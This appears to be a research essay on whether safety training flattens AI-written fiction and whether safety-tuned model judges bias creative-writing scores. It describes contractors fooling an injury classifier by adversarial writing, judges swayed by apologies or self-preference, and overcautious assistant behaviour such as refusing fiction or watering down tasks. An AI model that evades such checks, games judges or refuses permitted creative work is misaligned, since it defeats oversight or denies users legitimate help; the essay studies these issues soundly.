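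Other methods change the training examples. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a base model further on a varied collection of creative writing, then applies reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is expected to work better when the model already has a wide range of stories to draw on. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this emphasis on examples. It found that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Some models began with less variety than the target data and some with more, and fine-tuning could bring either kind closer to the target. So if SFT on assistant-written stories produces sameness, the stories are a more likely cause than SFT itself.

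In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) built their examples by having a base model and its tuned version write together. They generated three answers to each of 4,000 writing prompts from the Tulu 3 data. When the next word was hard to predict, the base model supplied it. The tuned model supplied the punctuation and the more predictable words, which kept the sentences coherent. The team put markers around the base model's passages and fine-tuned the tuned model on the results. The finished model inserts the markers itself and no longer needs the base model.

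Sahu and colleagues tested five models on story prompts and used the Vendi score, among other measures, for variety. GPT-5 mini marked relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and a reward model built by Chakrabarty's group marked writing quality from 1 to 10:

| Model | Vendi score: before | After | Relevance: before | After | Quality: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.91 | 4.75 | 3.99 | 3.39 | 5.93 | 6.65 |
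| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.68 | 4.17 | 4.26 | 3.84 | 6.17 | 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.36 | 3.36 | 4.91 | 4.31 | 5.84 | 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.26 | 3.93 | 3.36 | 3.02 | 6.56 | 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.52 | 3.29 | 4.76 | 4.01 | 7.39 | 6.32 |

Variety rose in all five models, and the quality score rose in all but the largest Qwen3. But every model also followed the prompt less closely, so some of the variety may come from stories that ignore part of the request. The Llama model also repeated names less. Among its stories for the same prompt, the share of proper nouns that were unique rose from 18 to 37 per cent.

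In a control, the team trained Llama on the same texts without the markers, and its Vendi score rose from 2.91 to 3.98. The examples alone produced more than half of the full gain. The markers accounted for the rest and helped preserve quality.

Three annotators compared sets of five very short stories that the original and retrained Llama models wrote for 50 prompts. They judged the retrained model more creative in 70.3 per cent of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4 per cent, but only the creativity result was statistically significant. They agreed on quality less often than chance would predict, and the team dropped that question.

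The main experiments covered variety, quality and mathematics, but not refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether the method also weakened safety training. The added text came partly from a base model, which has no safety training, and fine-tuning on it could have made the tuned model less cautious as well as less reliant on stock openings. If the retrained model also refused fewer harmful requests, the stories might have become more varied because the method had undone some of the safety training. Paech and colleagues' removal of stock phrases leaves the same question open.

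If a later test showed that refusals had stayed the same, developers would learn that a model can be both safe and more varied. They still wouldn't know why the original stories were flat, because new examples could teach a model to vary its stories whether the old habit came from raters' taste, assistant-written fiction or refusals. Better results from planning a story in advance wouldn't identify the cause either.

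Measuring safety and variety in the same models isn't enough to show that safety training reduces variety, either. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) measured both after applying four kinds of preference training to one 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT. By a measure of meaning, the answers were generally less varied than after SFT. But each kind of preference training used a mixture of 9,686 general examples and 10,796 safety examples. Without a run on the general examples alone, we can't tell whether the safety examples reduced variety more than the general ones did.

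## Does any experiment isolate the effect of safety training on fiction?

None of the closest experiments isolates the effect of safety training on fiction. In one, researchers removed the safety data from a model's training but did not have the model write stories. In another, researchers scored how well finished assistants play villains but had no assistant without safety training for comparison. In a third, people compared fiction with and without a safety filter, but they saw only one new sentence at a time, and the filter did not change the model that wrote the fiction.

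### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs two models that differ only in their safety data. Both should start from the same base model and go through the same training stages. Leaving out the safety examples would make one model's training shorter, so the experimenter should replace them with an equal number of ordinary examples. The same assistant should write the answers in both sets, because a model can pick up names and phrases from whoever wrote its examples. Training each version several times also helps, since two runs on identical data give slightly different models.

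Both models should then write stories from dark prompts, such as a murder or an abusive marriage, and from harmless ones. The measure must not reward safety itself, because a judge that penalizes gore would score the safety-trained model higher for a milder murder scene, which could hide a real loss. Refusals need a separate count, because including twenty identical refusals would look like extreme repetition, while dropping them would limit the comparison to prompts the model accepted.

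Suppose each model writes 20 stories for every prompt, and readers count how many clearly different plots they find. With invented numbers, the averages might be:

| Model | Harmless prompts | Dark prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety data | 12 | 11 |
| With safety data | 12 | 6 |

Safety training has cost this model five plots on dark prompts and none on harmless ones. The result could also look like this:

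| Model | Harmless prompts | Dark prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety data | 12 | 11 |
| With safety data | 7 | 6 |

Now the loss is five plots everywhere. Let *H* and *D* be the scores on harmless and dark prompts. The extra loss on dark prompts is

(*D*_with − *D*_without) − (*H*_with − *H*_without)

which is −5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The first result would matter to crime and horror writers, but it wouldn't explain why Elias and his lighthouse turn up when people simply ask for a story. We would need something like the second result to explain the common complaint about AI fiction.

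"Write a story" is a harmless prompt, but a writer could answer it with a murder. A model that has learned to avoid murder might never do so, and its stories would then vary less even if it wrote about other subjects as inventively as before. The harmless prompts should therefore include some that leave the subject open and some that fix it, such as a request for a story about a village baker. If variety fell only for the open prompts, the model would be avoiding subjects, as Hamilton and Mimno conjecture. If it fell for both kinds, the training would have affected the writing more generally.

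### Removing the safety data from Tulu 3

The closest match to this design in training is in *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the open training recipe that West and Potts used for some of their poems. The Tulu team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on its full set of examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then repeated the training with one kind of example left out each time. Researchers call this an ablation. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

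| Examples used in SFT | Safety | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of all 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.1 | 12.4 | 60.1 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 12.4 | 58.0 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 7.5 | 58.9 |
| Without persona data | 93.9 | 13.5 | 58.6 |
| Without mathematics | 93.5 | 12.0 | 58.2 |

AlpacaEval 2 tests answers to general requests. The persona data consists of tasks that a model wrote from the viewpoints of many invented people.

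Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18.4 points and left AlpacaEval 2 unchanged. The average of all 12 scores fell by about 2.1 points, and the drop in the safety score accounts for about 1.5 of those points. The other 11 scores fell by roughly 0.6 points on average, but they should have risen if safety examples made a model worse at everything. The team concluded that its safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it changed safety and little else.

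None of the 12 scores measures fiction. AlpacaEval 2 comes closest, but it assesses each answer separately, so it can't detect repetition across answers. The ablation therefore makes a general loss of ability unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a loss of variety.

Removing WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, affected general answers much more than removing the safety data did. WildChat also supplies about three-quarters of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, so ordinary chat examples could plausibly influence fiction. However, scores for general answers can't show whether those examples make stories more or less alike.

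The version without safety data also had some indirect safety training. It still scored 74.7 on safety, probably in part because other assistants had written many of its remaining examples. The team used GPT-4o to write new answers and kept WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had replied. Some WildChat users make harmful requests, and the team removed 5.4 per cent of the collection's examples after checking for overlap with its safety tests. The remaining conversations may well include refusals by GPT-4, and a model can learn caution from them. A stricter ablation would remove such replies from all the training data. Otherwise, the two models could write equally flat stories because both had learned from cautious assistants.

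The missing experiment would not take much compute. The team trained its final 8-billion-parameter SFT model in six hours on 32 GPUs. Someone could train the two versions again and collect a few thousand stories from each. The comparison should also continue through preference training, since Olmo 3's fiction lost much of its stylistic variety at that stage.

### Signs that safety data can affect ordinary answers

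There is some evidence that safety examples can influence answers unrelated to harm. People often prefer longer answers, and preference training can exaggerate this. An earlier team trained a model by reinforcement learning on general preferences, and its answers became much less concise. Janiak and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning on a mix of general and safety preferences, and their model did not become wordier. They suggest that the safety examples weakened the influence of length.

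Different teams trained these two models, so other choices could explain the difference. The suggestion is still plausible, because both kinds of example adjust the same weights. The harmless column of the table is needed because safety examples might change a story about a baker even though none of them mentions one. The direction of such a change is hard to predict, and here the safety examples may have counteracted a bad habit that came from raters.

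Another of their results fits the idea that safety training reduces variety. Of their four methods of preference training, only ORPO, which keeps training the model to imitate good answers while it learns from preferences, did not reduce the variety of meaning. ORPO also reduced unsafe answers the least. On one set of harmful requests, the starting model gave unsafe answers 91 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent after ORPO, 34 per cent after KTO, and 2 per cent after either DPO or reinforcement learning.

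ORPO, the method that changed safety least, was therefore the one that preserved variety. But it also kept answer lengths closest to the starting model's, so it may simply have changed the model less in every respect. Neither this study nor the stage-by-stage work on Olmo scored stories from two models that differed only in their safety data.

### How well do assistants play villains?

One way to look for a loss on dark material is to test how well models play villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 from each of four moral levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sorted the characters into these levels. They are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*; flawed but good people; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon,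 the sadistic boy king.

Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other language models then looked for places where the dialogue, actions or thoughts didn't fit the character, and gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the worst single one and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of a mistake in a long dialogue. A character with one inconsistency of severity 4 in ten turns would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 4.1.

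The average score fell at each moral level:

| Characters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. The pattern was the same when the prompt used a different form of address. Letting models reason first did not help them play villains.

The total drop of 0.59 is modest. One more inconsistency of severity 1 lowers the score by at least half a point, and speaking four fewer turns lowers it by 0.6, so part of the gap could come from shorter dialogue. Yi and colleagues do not name the judges or report any human ratings. A judge biased against villains could also have lowered the scores.

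Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, partly because models portrayed negative traits such as cruelty worse than positive ones, with average penalties of 3.41 and 3.16. The individual traits fit this explanation less well. "Loyal" had a penalty of 3.43 among the paragons, higher than "manipulative" (3.39) or "cruel" (3.33) among the villains, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would make loyalty hard to portray.

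Their other argument is that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked poorly as villains. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18, although it was near the top of a general chatbot ranking. But a model could come low on the villain list because it plays every character badly. The drop from paragons to villains is a better test. For the seven models that Yi and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning, these are the results without it:

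| Model | Paragons | Villains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has the largest drop, but the drops for Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-Max are almost as large, and the other Claude model is in the middle. Yi and colleagues did not measure how safe any of the models were, so the argument relies on their reputations for safety.

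A published example suggests a more specific fault, a loss of cunning. In a scene from a fantasy novel, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back in pieces. Claude's scene is flat because the characters are no longer cunning, though they are still aggressive. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression.

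A simpler explanation is that cunning is harder to write than open aggression, because a schemer's lines have to mislead another character while making sense to the reader. The villains that models played best include Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive thug of *Trainspotting*. Lack of practice might also matter, since villains make up only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the full collection, but it can't easily explain the poor results for egoists, who are more common there than paragons.

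The study covers only the bottom row of the two-by-two table, because every model it tested was a finished assistant. If a model without safety data also scored 0.59 lower on villains than on paragons, safety training would not be responsible for the drop. If it played both equally well, Yi and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

### Redwood's injury filter

In an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, people compared fiction written with and without a safety measure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted to make one kind of failure extremely rare, and chose the simple rule that no one could be injured in a story's next sentence. They counted anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise as an injury, including illness and death.

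The team tuned GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on fan fiction, then gave it three sentences of a story and had it generate a fourth. A separate classifier estimated the chance that the new sentence contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the program discarded the sentence and had the model generate another, up to 100 times.

The team improved the classifier with adversarial training. Contractors wrote passages in which someone was hurt but which the classifier failed to flag, and the team added these to the training data. Later rounds used automatic paraphrases of such passages and a tool that suggested which words to change. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one.

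The thresholds were very strict, at about 0.2 per cent. Of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a test set, each classifier missed only two or three. To measure the cost, contractors compared filtered and unfiltered continuations of 5,000 story openings. Ties counted as half a win, so 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality:

| Training of the classifier | Filtered version preferred | Harmless sentences rejected |
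|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 49.6% | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrased attacks | 49.2% | 27.8% |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 49.4% | 24.5% |

Each preference figure has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The filter therefore lowered quality very little, and adversarial training made no clear difference to it. A small loss is still likely, since all four figures are below 50, the third by slightly more than its margin of error.

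The team had chosen the thresholds to keep the loss small, using earlier comparisons in which the filtered text had to win at least 48 per cent of the time. The result shows that a strict filter can cause little loss, but a stricter one might cause more.

The averages also include many cases in which the filter had nothing to do. About three-quarters of ordinary continuations passed it, and for those the filtered and unfiltered versions should be equally good on average. If *w* is how often readers preferred the filtered version when the unfiltered sentence would have failed, the result for the final classifier implies

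0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × *w* = 0.494

so *w* is about 0.476. Even where the filter mattered, readers liked its replacement nearly as well. This figure counts an automatic loss whenever the program found no acceptable sentence in 100 attempts.

The experiment had people rate single sentences, so it can't show how filtering affects a whole story. Only 2.4 per cent of the unfiltered sentences in the test set contained an injury, so a reader who sees one sentence will rarely notice that injuries are missing. If injuries occurred independently, about 91 per cent of 100-sentence stories would contain at least one (1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰). The true share is lower because injuries cluster in fights and accidents, but a perfect filter would remove them from every story. No soldier would be wounded and no detective would find a fresh victim, and people rating one sentence at a time wouldn't detect the change.

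The strict threshold also removed some threats as well as injuries. One classifier rejected the line "I will have him", although nobody is hurt in it. Losing one threat hardly matters, but losing most of them would make a thriller much less tense. The study also didn't ask contractors to compare several continuations of one opening for variety. Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether such strict thresholds would work for open-ended writing.

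The adversarial training also changed only the classifier, not GPT-Neo. Safety training changes the model that does the writing, so it could affect even stories in which no rule applies.

### What laboratory rules ask of fiction

The rules developers publish for their models' behaviour show whether they want tame stories. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training. Its list of an overcautious model's faults includes refusing to engage with clearly hypothetical scenarios or fiction, moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and quietly delivering a watered-down version of a task. The document also says that creative writing can have great value and may explore sexual abuse, crime or torture "from complex perspectives".

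The permission has limits, because Claude is supposed to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using it "as a shield", for example to get instructions for a crime. A company that builds a fiction-writing product on Claude can ask it to depict violence, but Claude may hold back if the user appears to be a child. These rules could lead Claude to leave technical details out of a poisoning scene, but they give it no reason to have the poisoner apologise.

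In the villain study, Yi and colleagues argue that deceitful characters conflict with training for honesty. But Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, and they explicitly exempt false things Claude says while playing a role at a user's request, so Claude may have Maeve lie to Erawan as much as the plot requires. If Claude still makes her blunt, it has either learned the rule too broadly or can't write her any better.

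OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to the commentator thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the early-2025 version allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts, a clear change from the refusals writers met with GPT-3.5 in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Spec covered teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in users' questions and clarity about a model's limits. The notes list no change to the rules on fiction.

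These rules are good evidence that the two companies do not intend their models to avoid dark themes altogether, but much weaker evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

The constitution also describes how training could have an unintended effect. In Anthropic's experience, training Claude to behave in a fairly narrow way often broadly affects its understanding of what it is. Anthropic gives the example that if Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, a model trained on many refusals could come to see itself as cautious in general, and then write cautious stories even about harmless subjects such as bakers and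 lighthouse keepers. This is the most plausible way for safety training to flatten harmless fiction, and it would show up in the table as a loss in both columns. Anthropic raises the concern about training in general and gives no measurements for stories.

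## Do safety-tuned judges bias the scores?

Safety training could distort creative-writing scores even if it had no effect on the stories, because nearly all the language models used as judges are safety-trained. Studies have found that judges favour AI prose over human prose and rate refusals more favourably than users do. None of these studies compared judges with and without safety training on the same fiction, so they can't show that safety training is the cause.

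Suppose a Claude model scores four stories that readers like equally: a gentle one of its own, a gentle one by GPT, a violent one by GPT and a gentle one by a person. If Claude scores its own story above GPT's gentle one, it shows self-preference. If it scores both gentle AI stories above the human one, it favours AI prose in general. If it scores GPT's violent story below GPT's gentle one, it penalises dark content. Of these three biases, only the last has an obvious link to safety training.

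Each bias affects a leaderboard differently. Self-preference helps the judge's own developer. A preference for AI prose raises every model's score, so it hardly changes their order, but it distorts any comparison with human authors. A penalty on dark content lowers the scores of the models that write the most of it.

### Judges and their own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above text that human annotators consider equally good. The researchers tested three models on summaries, not fiction. Each model could identify its own summaries more often than chance without any training for the task. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at this, self-preference rose or fell in proportion. Hiding the author's name is therefore not enough to prevent the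 bias, since a model can recognise its own style.

Later work questioned how much of the measured preference was bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model which always chooses its own answer over a much weaker model's may be right. If a judge prefers its own stories in 70 per cent of comparisons and readers prefer them in 65 per cent, only the extra five points suggest bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that when the same few models act as both writers and judges, each judge compares itself with a different set of rivals, so the judges' results aren't comparable.

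The same difficulty applies to EQ-Bench, where a Claude judge put Claude Opus 4.7 first in April 2026. The ranking could reflect self-preference, better stories or both, and only readers' verdicts on the same pairs could show which. Mazur's ranking was less exposed to this problem because it used a panel in which no single judge had much influence.

### Judges and AI prose in general

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested fiction directly. It used 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 20 stories from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, written from other prompts on the same forum. Then 115 readers and one judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written them.

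Llama scored each quality in a separate request. In early trials, the team had asked for all 11 scores at once, and they tended to rise and fall together. Mazur's scores may be closely correlated for the same reason.

These are some of the average marks, with the overall averages calculated from the published figures:

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
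|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Average of all 11 | 3.15 | 3.30 | 4.49 | 4.89 |

Llama rated the AI stories higher on every quality, and each difference was statistically significant. The readers also rated the AI stories significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, but their marks for the other qualities did not differ significantly.

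The difference between the judge and the readers is smaller than this contrast suggests. On average, Llama marked the AI stories 0.40 points higher and the readers marked them 0.14 points higher, a difference of about a quarter of a point. For overall creativity, the two gaps were almost the same. Llama's marks varied much less than the readers', which made small differences easier to detect. But Llama also gave every AI story full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so its preference may have been stronger than the scale could show.

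The readers' ratings are also a rough standard. Each story received only about two. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Readers of the translations saw human plots in an AI's words, which could have made the human and AI stories seem more alike.

Tutone and colleagues call Llama's preference a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so the result shows a preference for AI prose in general. If EQ-Bench's judge has the same preference, that could help explain why it scored leading models slightly above *The New Yorker*.

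Llama also predicted poorly which human-written stories readers would like. The rank correlation between its ratings and readers' ratings was 0.01 for surprise and 0.23 for creativity. It was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on visible detail. Readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise, while Llama's correlated mainly with its ratings for elaboration and had no significant correlation with those for surprise.

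The preference for AI writing can reverse when a judge sees the author's name. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that people and AI judges are both biased against work labelled as AI-written, and that AI judges are more so. A benchmark that hides authorship avoids this bias but can still have the one that Tutone and colleagues measured.

The study used a single tuned judge, Llama, and did not compare it with an untuned one. Llama's preferences may have come from web text, assistant-written examples or raters' choices, and the result gives no particular reason to attribute them to safety training.

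### Refusals, apologies and cheerful answers

Paech, who developed EQ-Bench, acknowledges that its judge penalises erotica severely. This observation is the most direct evidence on dark or adult fiction, but it doesn't establish that the judge also marks down murder, cruelty or despair. The experiments that might help explain the penalty used other kinds of text.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares how people and AI models judge refusals. The human judgments came from Chatbot Arena, where people send a request, see answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge nearly 50,000 of the same pairs. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, from technical ones, which cite limitations such as having no access to current news.

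Users declared many more ties than the judges did, so raw win rates are hard to compare. Leaving out the ties gives these shares of wins:

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges still preferred most other answers to ethical refusals, but they were much more lenient about these refusals than users were. They were only slightly more lenient than users about technical refusals. After adjusting for length and other differences, Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama did and 12 when GPT-4o did.

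Pasch suggests that the judges recognise the behaviour their own training rewarded. That is plausible, but a user who asks for something and gets a lecture also has a personal reason to be annoyed, while a judge has no stake in the request. Human bystanders might also have sided with some of the refusals, especially of nasty requests. Pasch did not test bystanders or untuned judges, and leaves the cause open.

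Pasch's judges did not favor disclaimers more than users did. This result is more relevant to fiction than the one for refusals, because when a story is too dark for an assistant, it will often soften the story or add a warning, which resembles a disclaimer more than a refusal. Refusals may also never reach a fiction ranking, since some rankings, such as Mazur's, exclude them.

A judge can also respond to cautious wording when the content is unchanged. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models which of two answers was safer. The answers came from 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and sexual content. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. For example, one answer to a request for tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory apologised, said it could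 not respond and then supplied the tweets anyway.

GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic version safer. Its net preference for that version, the share of wins minus the share of losses, was 97 points. Eight other judges also favored it, by 39 to 83 points. Command R Plus was almost neutral, at −2, and the smaller Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points.

The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and lowered it by 8 when Command R was. These figures can't be applied to fiction, because the judges were rating safety rather than quality and few stories begin with an apology. But they do show that tuned judges can react to the same sign of caution in opposite ways, so tuning doesn't always make a judge favor it.

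A bias toward cheerful text could matter more for stories, since it would favour happy endings. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this bias in JudgeBiasBench, a test of 12 biases built from pairs of assistant answers that people had compared. For the sentiment test, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed emotional language from the better answer and added it to the worse one. In the published example, the right answer to a sum is worded with regret, while the wrong one is described as "wonderful and exciting".

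The bias sensitivity rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

*BSR* = (verdicts right before and wrong after) / (verdicts right before)

A rate of zero means the new tone never misled the judge. Some verdicts may change for reasons other than tone, so a low rate could be mostly noise.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, EQ-Bench's first judge, had a rate of 5.5 per cent for sentiment, compared with 22.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.4 per cent for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. So emotional tone seldom misled the stronger judge, at least when one answer was clearly better. The benchmark doesn't cover the harder case of two equally good stories, one happy and one sad.

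It does include a rare comparison of judges built from tuned and untuned models. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a reversal rate for sentiment of 9.3 per cent (about 28 of 301 verdicts), and one built on Meta's tuned version had a rate of 8.6 per cent (about 27 of 314). A third, built on a Tulu 3 version of the same model, had a rate of 12.4 per cent.

These results show no sign that Meta's tuning, which included safety training, created a preference for cheerful answers. The test used general requests, so it can't rule out such a preference in fiction. The preference data used to turn each model into a judge could also have given the judges similar preferences.

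### How a penalty on dark stories changes a ranking

Suppose two models each write ten stories in answer to open prompts. Readers slightly prefer model A's stories, and the judge agrees with readers about everything except that it takes one point off each dark story. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dark stories out of ten | 6 | 1 |
| Readers' average mark | 8.0 | 7.7 |
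| Judge's average mark | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Model B now comes first, although readers prefer A. Let *Q* be a model's average mark from readers, *d* its share of dark stories and *k* the judge's penalty. The judge's gap between the models is

(*Q*_A − *Q*_B) − *k*(*d*_A − *d*_B)

which here is 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.2. The order reverses once the penalty exceeds 0.6 points.

If both models write the same number of dark stories, the last term is zero, so the bias lowers both averages but doesn't change the gap between them. This is more likely when the prompt fixes the subject. If the prompt asks for a murder scene, both models will write one, and a judge that penalizes murder scenes will give both a lower score.

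Even then, one model may describe the killing while the other has a neighbour hear about it the next morning, and the second model may avoid the penalty. A benchmark that mixes fixed and open prompts could therefore be fair on some prompts and biased on others, and readers could not tell which from the average score.

The bias is also unlikely to cancel out in comparisons with human authors. The fully tuned Olmo model wrote far less conflict than the *New Yorker* authors whose stories it continued. A judge biased against conflict would penalise the authors' writing more often, regardless of which text was better.

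A judge's bias matters more when its verdicts become training data, as GPT-4o's did for Olmo 2. If a judge regularly prefers the milder of two equally good drafts, training on its preferences makes mild drafts more likely, so the bias would help flatten fiction as well as skew the scores. Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which judges' preferences, rather than users' expectations, shape later models.

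### A taste for ornate prose

Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that judges simply reward bland writing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig began with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then added more and more words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked GPT models to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten.

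The models consistently rated nonsense above the plain text. One extreme, high-scoring version included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The effect appeared in every model Heilig tested, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and persisted when the models reasoned before answering.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, a benchmark that reuses published examples could make a judge look better than it is.

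Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, doubted that people are very different from the models. His doubt has some support, since a Commonwealth prize judge admired Jamir Nazir's dense imagery. Heilig's plain text was also only three flat sentences, so the test compared dull prose with nonsense. A test with good plain prose would better show how judges treat real stories.

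In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues had six language models choose from 200 story requirements based on narrative theory. The models consistently prioritized style over events, characters and setting, whether the instructions were neutral or asked for quality or creativity. The experiment measured what models choose for a story rather than how they score one, but the result is consistent with Surge's example of an EQ-Bench judge that preferred an overdecorated story.

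Tutone and colleagues' results complicate this picture. They compared Llama's marks with each story's perplexity, which measures how unexpected the words are to a language model. For a story of *N* tokens, each with probability *P*(*tᵢ*) given the text before it,

*PPL* = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *P*(*tᵢ*))

Llama tended to give higher marks to stories with lower perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds easier to predict, even when scoring originality and novelty. Heilig's nonsense must be hard to predict, yet GPT scored it highly. The two judges may reward different qualities, or the same judge may reward both familiar prose in an ordinary story and a string of grand words.

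Heilig's results count against the claim that judges reward dull sentences, but they don't test whether judges penalize dark content. A judge could reward ornate wording and still mark down a story about a murder.

### A crossed test of judges

To test whether safety training changes how a model judges fiction, researchers should give the same stories to a group of readers and to two models that differ only in whether they had safety training. The Tulu 3 team's models with and without safety examples could serve as the judges, since both can follow instructions. But they are small, and the small Llama model tested on LitBench was a poor judge. A larger pair would make a small bias easier to detect.

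With invented numbers, the average marks might be:

| | Harmless stories | Dark stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| Judge without safety training | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Judge with safety training | 7.9 | 6.9 | −1.0 |

Both judges are more generous than readers on harmless stories, but that alone doesn't favour either kind of story. To find a judge's bias against dark stories, subtract the readers' difference from the judge's:

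*B* = (*D*_judge − *H*_judge) − (*D*_readers − *H*_readers)

Here *D* and *H* are the average marks for dark and harmless stories. The bias is −0.2 for the judge without safety training and −1.2 for the judge with it. Safety training would account for one point of the second judge's penalty, and something else would account for the remaining 0.2.

The experiment needs human readers because the judges' scores alone would show that they disagree, but not which one is closer to human taste. If readers had also marked the dark stories one point lower, the safety-trained judge would be the accurate one. The readers should include people who enjoy crime or horror, because an average score from people who avoid those genres would be a poor measure of the stories' quality.

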